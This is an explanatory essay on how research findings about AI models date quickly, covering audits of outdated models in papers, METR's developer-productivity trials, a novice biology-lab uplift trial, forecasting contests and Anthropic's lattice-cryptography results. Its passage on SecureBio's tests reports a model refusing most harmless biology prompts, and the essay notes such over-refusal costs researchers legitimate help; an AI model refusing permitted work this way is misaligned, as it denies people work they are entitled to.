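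These omissions matter more because about 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested, and such wording became more common each year. The Oxford team did name its models, but Gringras and Salahshoor think the problem with such trials arises later, when other people cite them.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. The models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference that chance could easily explain.

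### The missing test dates

The figure of 10.45 depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests, because only 18.4% of the full texts stated this. For all other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, roughly how long journals take to publish a paper after receiving it. They also tried other assumptions.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in points | Growth of the gap per year |
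|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, about three months of progress at the recent pace. This is the most reliable measurement in the audit because none of the dates had to be guessed.

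The figure could be so low because researchers who record their test dates are also more careful about which model they test. Or the typical study may take about a year from test to publication, in which case the other papers were nearly as up to date when researchers ran the tests. The result for 365 days, 3.83 points, fits the second explanation well, but the audit can't rule out the first. Papers that give test dates are also an unusual group, making up 28% of full texts in medicine but only 5% in programming.

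The uncertainty matters less to someone reading a newly published paper. The top row of the table is calculated as if researchers had run the tests for nearly every paper on publication day, so it approximates the gap that readers face, about 15 points. Because the dates are missing, it is unclear how much of that gap already existed when the researchers ran their tests.

### Other weak points in the audit

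Many papers don't say which model they tested. In 1,897 of them, the main model is identified only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor count as GPT-3.5. If they assume instead that everyone used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median falls to 2.21. That assumption is too generous, because of 75 such papers that ran tests after GPT-4o's release and named a model in the full text, 46 had used an older model. Leaving out every paper with an unspecified ChatGPT gives a median of 7.49, which is a sensible lower estimate if the 180-day assumption is right.

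Using a language model to read the papers is a smaller problem. Gringras and Salahshoor independently coded a sample themselves and agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. That was below the standard they had set in advance, and their plan required them to stop and fix the problem. They instead used a mechanical rule, taking the highest-scoring model each paper had tested. This rule favours the papers. Taking the model furthest from the frontier would have raised the median to 14.01.

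The search also found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two large subject categories. In a sample of the missed papers, the models studied were slightly further behind the frontier, so a complete search would probably not have reduced the gap.

A more basic objection is that the frontier model may be the wrong comparison. Gringras and Salahshoor compare against the highest-scoring model whatever it costs, but a hospital may only be able to afford a cheaper one. They planned a second comparison with affordable models but lacked the historical prices for it.

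A study that tested an older model can still reach a correct conclusion, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many would reach a different conclusion with a newer model.

### Counting in days

A simpler measure is model age, the time between a model's release and the appearance of a study that tests it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) reports it for 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. Counting only the newest model in each study, the median age was 281 days. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post before peer review. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a publicly available successor when the study appeared.

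Only three studies had clearly rerun some of their tests on a newer model. Fast publication, whether in a journal or as a preprint, didn't guarantee that the models tested were recent. One journal article came out three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 had tested models between 455 and 722 days old.

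Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety and coded them alone, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. But the difference between journals and preprints is large, and it also appears in the much bigger medical literature.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, dated January 2023 to June 2026. For about half of them, the researchers could calculate the time from a model's release to the study's publication. The average grew from four months at the start of the period to eighteen months at the end.

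Some of that growth is automatic, because a model that its maker has stopped updating keeps getting older. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the average lag would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023. Researchers offset about 56% of the expected growth by moving to newer models. This is similar to the partial catching-up in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, although the two measures are different.

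The most rigorous studies, randomised controlled trials, tested the oldest models. Only 84 of the 11,628 records were trials of this kind. The median trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Trials also gave less detail about their models. Of the trials that named a model in the title or abstract, half specified the version or an equivalent detail there, against 83% of studies that compared several models.

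### Slow review or old choices?

Journal review contributes to the lag. At the recent pace, the frontier advances about 7 points in 180 days. Gringras and Salahshoor cite typical publication delays of 97 days in scientific reasoning, 189 in medicine and 231 in education. The gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and largest in education, at 12.63.

But review can't explain the whole lag. GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, was the most common main model in papers published in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. A team that published in January 2026 after a year of work could have used o1, which scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o.

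Comparing journal articles with preprints doesn't settle how much of the gap comes from researchers choosing weaker models, because some of the difference between the two groups comes from publication delay. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for arXiv papers, but they assumed the same 180-day publication delay for both. Authors can post on arXiv soon after finishing their tests, so the true gap for those papers is probably larger than 2.91, and the gap for journal articles is probably smaller than 12.63.

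Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that published research describes older models more because of which models researchers choose than because of delay. In their data, 62% of randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. They conclude that rigorous research could be more current if researchers chose different models.

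Their data don't establish this. They measure delay from the release of the latest version of a model family available when a study appears, even if the researchers tested an earlier version. If a trial used the original GPT-4 and took two years, an update to GPT-4 in the meantime would hide most of the delay. The comparison also includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it can't rule out an effect of slow research. The 62% figure also combines teams that chose an outdated model with teams whose model became outdated during the study. For example, a team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 chose a current model, but it fell out of date while they recruited patients.

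Cost and access probably also influence the choice of model, though none of the three audits measured them. Testing the best models is expensive, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn that academic groups whose grants don't cover it may be left testing older models that they can use for free. Gringras and Salahshoor had themselves planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers, but to save money they switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much for the same text. The cheaper model was better at judging whether an abstract was about AI in general.

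Faster research can mean less independent checking. Iacono finished the audit in two days with the help of a model that OpenAI had released that month, but nobody else checked the coding. Companies can test their newest models before anyone else, but they are checking their own products. Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Axios that this is why peer-reviewed research is still needed.

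### Rules for reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Journals would reject a paper without review unless it met three of the items by giving the exact version of the model, stating whether its claims concern the frontier or a more ordinary model, and saying whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences.

Surprisingly, the three requirements don't include the test date, although missing dates caused the largest uncertainty in the audit itself. A separate specification of the checklist requires the date and the version but drops the other two requirements. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. Both should require the date, because it takes only a few words to report and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

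Rules alone may not change much. Researchers following CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials, should already report the algorithm's version. But researchers evidently report such details selectively. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 97% gave the model's version but only 51% gave the date the researchers used it. Journals could enforce the rules by asking for the details on the submission form. Gringras and Salahshoor also want funders to pay for access to better models, and they plan to repeat their audit in 2028.

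Better reporting would reveal the lag without shortening it. Iacono's proposals go further and aim to preserve "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion is still supported after the models have changed. Authors would write "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" instead of "large language models achieve 68%". When a journal accepts their paper, authors would add a note listing important new models and the conclusions these might affect. Findings about how people behave may not need an update, but a claim that AI can't do something often will need one.

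For such claims, Iacono suggests choosing a small set of revealing cases in advance and rerunning them on a newer model. Suppose a team tested GPT-4o on 500 diagnoses and set aside 50 of the hardest. If GPT-4o got 20 of those right and its successor gets 42, readers know the old score no longer describes current models, and the team has repeated only a tenth of the work. The team keeps the original results in the paper and adds the new ones in a dated supplement.

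Trials with patients are harder to update because they can't be rerun quickly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either commit to the newest model when they register the trial or design the trial so that they can replace the model partway through. Replacing the model keeps the evidence more current but leaves less of it for each model. If a trial with 300 patients changes models twice at equal intervals, only 100 patients will have used the latest one.

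## Which findings about AI survive a change of model?

Updating a study is expensive, so it helps to know which conclusions need updating. Suppose researchers report that GPT-4o gets 68% of a set of diagnoses right, and that doctors who see its answers stop looking for other explanations. The 68% is a poor guide to the next model's accuracy, but doctors may well treat its answers in the same way. In Iacono's terms, the finding about the doctors keeps its claim currency for longer. Iacono sorts claims about AI into four kinds.

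| Kind of claim | Example | How quickly it is likely to date |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | A model's score on a test, or "AI can't do this" | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the test set-up |
| Behaviour of a product in use | Which requests a chatbot refuses, and what it costs | Fast, whenever the company changes the product |
| Error patterns and their causes | The type of case a model gets wrong, and why | It varies, since a pattern may persist when the score improves |
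| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, the way a team organises its work | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

Iacono hasn't tested this proposal as a timetable for when findings expire, and leaves open whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same row.

The top row is the least controversial. On a benchmark of real programming problems, OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, which came out fifteen months later. Iacono warns that the two tests used different set-ups, so the new model may not account for the whole gain.

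The test set-up can even reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a rerun in which the newer model was 11.4 points behind, but ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older one. On tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model led by 7 points. Leaving out the slow tasks may favour a slow model, so it remains unclear which is better. But the published ranking might have been misleading from the start for anyone who gave the newer model more time.

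Claims in the second row can become outdated without a new model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers to see which they refuse. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results barely changed between 6 October and 5 November. But one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%, so a paper that reported the October figure would have been wrong about the same model a month later.

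### Forecasters against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus has repeated one comparison often enough to show how a claim about AI ability becomes outdated. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, estimate the chances of the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well.

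| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025 the professionals were clearly ahead and their lead had been growing, but a year later it had almost disappeared. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would occur by chance about 94% of the time.

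In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he judged that this was probably true when he wrote it, but that AI was now close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so his judgment calls for some caution, but the Metaculus figures support it.

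The old claim that professionals forecast better than AI survived in narrower forms. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the claim still held for the average bot. It also held for the best few professionals, since four of the ten individually beat every bot.

A second comparison is harder to interpret. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on its own benchmark (superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record). Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had convincingly beaten it. A good score on those questions may therefore depend heavily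 on the market price.

### Developers who felt faster

The best-known finding about how AI affects people's work was in doubt within a year, even though such findings belong in the bottom row of Iacono's table and so should last longest.

It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomised trial with 16 programmers, who worked on large, mature software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, 246 in all, and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. When it was, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

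change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took about 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts made less accurate predictions. Economists expected a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers expected 38%.

Earlier studies mostly found that AI helped. Some set artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server. Others counted lines of code or completed tasks, which can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this second problem by having the programmers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it.

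Becker and colleagues were careful not to overgeneralize their result. They examined 21 possible explanations for it and found evidence for five, several of them specific to expert programmers on big projects with high standards. They also said future models might well speed up the same people on the same kind of work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that using AI changed task time by an estimated −18% for the returning programmers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

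METR doesn't trust these figures, because too many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

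A trial can miss most of AI's effect if programmers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut five of them to nine hours and the other five to two hours, saving 45% of the time overall. If the programmer submits only the first five, the trial finds a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. An increase is likely, since the returning programmers' result moved a long way toward a speed-up despite a bias in the other direction, but the size of the speed-up is unknown.

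The slowdown was a finding about people at work, but it didn't last because it depended on how good the tools were, and they improved. Iacono allows for this by asking researchers to consider whether the mechanism behind a finding depends on the model's ability. That seems a better guide to whether a finding will last than the subject of the claim.

The gap between how fast the programmers felt and how fast they were is more likely to last, because it concerns people's judgement of their own work. Nobody has been able to check it properly with newer tools. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. An early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the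 highest estimates were exaggerated. But the survey measured perceived value rather than speed, and it can't show how large any exaggeration is.

Epoch AI tried to replace a comparison group with language models' estimates of how long engineers would have needed to write the same code without AI. It treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them. It could also assign each programmer to work with or without AI for the whole experiment. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

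### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. Such help could also reach people who want to make a dangerous virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only internet access. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

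Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at keeping cells alive (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group) and got further through the steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Their later combined analysis of all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

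Whether newer models would change the result depends on why the novices failed. A better model would help if the advice was wrong, but improving the written advice might not help much if the novices lacked the kind of tacit skill that the builders of the TEA laser had to learn from one another.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the original study. One core task required novices to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do on a computer, and then join them in the laboratory. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces and 12 completed the task, an apparent success rate of 21% at the practical stage. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method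 in their last attempt, so success at the practical stage could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This makes the original result a weaker guide to current AI. But it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, because nobody had to carry out the new advice, and in November the authors still described a trial with newer models as future work.

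In the trial, about 7% of novices completed the core tasks with the internet alone. This result hardly depends on the models, so it will remain a useful baseline whatever AI companies release. Experts had previously disagreed about this baseline.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments and companies must decide how to handle such risks while the findings are still changing. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to harm.

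People who favour waiting can point to the laboratory trial. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Specialists and superforecasters expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the trial's core tasks. Policymakers who relied on that forecast would have assumed a much larger effect than the trial found. Forecasts of biological risk also converged once the forecasters had seen the result and one another's estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

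Unnecessary safeguards also do harm. When a model refuses most harmless biology questions, as one did in SecureBio's October tests, researchers lose help with legitimate work. And a company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later if a trial finds a problem.

The case for acting early rests on timing and irreversible harms. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but good safeguards take months to develop. A company can't withdraw a model's files once it has published them for anyone to download. A small trial that finds no significant effect may also reassure people more than it should.

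The two sides can accept the same trial results and still disagree about how likely a disaster is during a year of waiting and how much a safeguard costs. As a rough example, suppose a safeguard costs society 10 units a year and would prevent a disaster costing 1,000. If the chance of the disaster during that year is 2%, the expected loss from waiting is 20 units, so acting is better. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is 5 units, so waiting is better.

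Rapid model releases weaken the case for waiting for more research. A policymaker who waits a year for a study normally gets an answer to the question, but a study of AI describes last year's models, and someone can always argue for waiting until the next study.

The METR post suggests separating the decision to build safeguards from the decision to use them. Companies would start building and testing safeguards before any trial shows that they are needed, and would decide in advance which results would require their use. This is less burdensome than imposing every safeguard immediately, and it avoids months of delay after a worrying result. It works less well for models that anyone can download, because their users can remove the safeguards.

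### Bringing old findings up to date

When no study of the current model exists, researchers can extend a trend from earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023. It estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles at least every eight months, where length is the time a human expert would need. This length passed one hour in mid-2025. If the trend continued, it would have passed four hours by December 2026.

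The institute says its report should not be read as a forecast, and the Metaculus scores support that caution. A straight line through the first four seasons would have put the bots about 30 points behind by early 2026, but they were 1.25 points behind. Four noisy results are much weaker evidence than tests of 30 models, but long trends can also change. Still, extrapolating from a trend is usually better than assuming that nothing has changed since the last study.

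Researchers can also rerun a small part of the original study, as Iacono recommends for claims that are both important and likely to change. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether newer models still gave the bad advice the novices had received. This check required no laboratory or new volunteers. Iacono notes that nobody has yet tested how well partial reruns predict the results of full ones.

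A partial rerun can mislead because a small sample gives only a rough answer. If a model would solve 40% of all the cases, its score on 50 cases picked at random could easily fall anywhere between 26% and 54%. A rerun of that size would detect a large improvement in ability but not a modest one.

Testing a new model only on the cases that the old one failed creates a different problem, because luck can look like progress. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 cases, and fails 50. If researchers give it those 50 again, it will solve about 25 of them without having improved. They can account for this by running the old model again alongside the new one, provided that the company still offers the old model.

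The most thorough solution is to fix the test in advance and let the models change. Metaculus does this with seasonal contests, each with new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. A team of professionals provides the comparison. The drawback is the wait for the events to happen.

Laboratory trials could work similarly. The METR post proposes running one every six months, or a continuous trial that recruits new participants as companies release new models. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. The organiser thinks the main shortage is people who can run such trials well.

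Hong and colleagues allowed some change of models during their eight-week trial. GPT-5 became available to their AI group on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Their result therefore describes the best models available at the time rather than any particular one.

A continuous trial would need either many participants or a more sensitive measure. If 30 novices used each new model and 5% completed the core tasks, only one or two people would succeed with each model, too few to compare it with the last. Recording how many steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues also did, would reveal differences between models much sooner.

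## How does the spread of knowledge among people limit trust in AI?

Most people who would act on a new finding can't judge it themselves. A hospital IT manager choosing an encryption method doesn't read papers on number theory. The manager follows a software supplier, which follows a standards agency. The agency's staff rely partly on academic cryptographers, few of whom can follow a new attack in detail. Hardwig described this kind of chain. Nobody in it needs to understand everything, but each person has to know enough to tell whether to believe the next.

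AI can greatly shorten the first step without shortening the later ones. If a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof in a day, but four people in turn each need two weeks to read about the result, ask others about it and decide whether to rely on it, the last person acts on it after just over eight weeks.

### An attack on lattice cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography is a recent example of this chain. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic. The leading replacements rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US standards agency NIST vetted the candidates publicly, and its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six public conferences between April 2018 and September 2025. In August 2024 NIST (2024) published its first three final standards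 and encouraged administrators to start switching as soon as possible. Two of the three, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices. Nobody has proved that these two are secure, and people trust them largely because experts have tried for years to break them and failed.

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers a set of results found by an internal version of Claude. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that rumours circulated for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA. Meanwhile 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such discoveries. When Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November, there was still no public evidence of a practical break.

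Anthropic published four papers the next day, together with Lean proofs. Three of them support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack by quantum computer on structured lattices, the efficient kind that the standards use. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the number of steps it takes grows roughly as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

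where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks (the rank), and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows slowly for an attack on encryption. Leaving out poly(k) and taking logarithms to base 2, it gives 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256 and 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

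But the two standards increase security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, and the number of operations the attack needs rises steeply with the number of blocks. The panel estimated that breaking even the smallest keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer, and even those are infeasible in practice.

### Who relied on whom

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote about the attack in *Now It Can Be Told* a few hours before the paper came out, when outsiders knew little more than its title. He assumed that the result was correct and told his readers that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he also said that current encryption was in no imminent danger. Once he could read the paper, he added that the computation required depends heavily on the rank, so the effect on real systems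 might depend on whether somebody can improve that part. Tsai (2026) quotes this addition in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Anyone who read only the first version would have been more worried than the evidence justified.

The panel could publish its assessment on the same day as the papers only because some members had had the results for two weeks. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and build systems that let them quickly replace one method with another. That evening, American time, Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) assured the internet company's customers that their data was safe.

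In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, published on 1 December, Keegan Ryan (2026) of the security firm Trail of Bits gave separate advice to researchers, organisations that use the standards, and everyone else. He told the organisations to do nothing for now, since a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys was a bigger risk than the attack. He cited Anthropic's own paper for the claim that the attack was impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He deferred to NIST, which had not yet commented, on the future of the standards, and expected the matter to take weeks or months to sort out.

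Two days later NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it told organisations to speed up the switch. It gave no technical reasons, so a reader who accepts its conclusion is trusting the agency's record and staff. That is reasonable, but a supplier who cites Anthropic, Cloudflare, Ryan and NIST doesn't have four independent confirmations.

The Lean proofs supported only part of what these people told the public.

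| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The attack solves certain lattice problems in the stated number of steps | A proof, which Lean has checked |
| Breaking the smallest real keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | The panel's estimate, made with help from AI models |
| Claude found no better attack using ordinary computers | Anthropic's account of its own search |
| Somebody will probably improve the attack soon | Expert judgement |
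| The current standards are secure | Years of failed attacks, and NIST's assessment |
| Organisations should keep switching | A comparison of risks |

The panel's statement doesn't mention the Lean proofs. Richard DeMillo, one of the critics of OpenAI's 722 papers, correctly pointed out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that formal correctness doesn't establish every published claim, and that a better growth rate doesn't imply a usable attack. The Lean proofs settled whether the algorithm works, but an IT manager needed to know about the other rows.

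The public verdict came even faster in a similar case that summer. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours later. They had had weeks to check the attack, because Anthropic had given it to them in June, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. In both cases the public saw a quick verdict because experts had already done the slow work of checking in private.

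People had been free to try to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. Years of failed attempts by people are weaker evidence of security if AI can find attacks that people miss. Failed attempts by AI could replace some of that evidence if outsiders hear about them. The panel therefore asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent on each.

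### When nobody outside can look

Two days after the lattice papers, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The government bodies said these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but didn't name the systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Experts had to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the government wanted removed and inferred that there might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.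 Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

All four are well informed, but readers had no way to decide which to believe, whereas a sceptic of the lattice papers could check the proof. Secrecy may be justified here, since publishing a working attack would help criminals before anyone could defend against it. But it makes trust depend entirely on the reputations of a few people, some of whom aren't allowed to explain themselves.

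### Why useful things spread slowly

Convincing people took a long time before AI too, even with good evidence. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers drew on a study of Iowa farmers deciding whether to plant hybrid maize. The new seed yielded roughly 20% more, but farmers took about nine years on average to adopt it after first hearing of it. They most often heard of it first from a salesman, but neighbours did more to persuade them. Many tried it on part of their land first.

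Rogers concluded that an innovation spreads faster when it is clearly better than what people have, fits their habits, is simple and easy to try, and lets them see how others have fared with it. He later added that preventive measures spread especially slowly because people who adopt them see no immediate benefit. New encryption is such a measure, since nothing happens when it works.

People can also accept a technology long before they gain much from it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David asked why electricity took so long to make factories more productive. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery around 1900 and reached half only about two decades later. At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The big gains came when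 they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners accepted that motors worked, but they had to put up new buildings, and somebody had to learn how to design them.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones explained why people who rely on one another's work come to know less of it. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, so they study for longer, or specialise more narrowly and join larger teams. Jones found that American inventors' age at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. As people specialise more narrowly, fewer of them can check a given claim, and the claim passes through more people before it reaches everyone else.

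### Does AI spread like electricity?

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that a better model speeds up the early stages, while laws, training, habits and the risk of harm determine how fast the last one goes. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests, but in real hospitals missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

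In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after a year in which AI had solved famous open problems. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where people can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks. That fits the uneven spread of AI so far. Programmers, who can run a test in seconds, have handed far more of their work to AI than judges have.

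The opposing view is that AI differs from electricity because it reaches users through phones and computers they already own, and because it can explain itself. A reader can ask a chatbot at any hour to explain a lattice attack at whatever level suits them, whereas a farmer could not learn from the maize itself why it grew better.

The adoption figures give this view some support. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40% of working-age American adults had used the technology by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached about 20% after three years. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT alone had around 700 million weekly users by July 2025. More than a billion people now use AI.

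Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, while a chatbot is free to try. They add that usage in 2024 took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Usage has surely grown since, which weakens this point.

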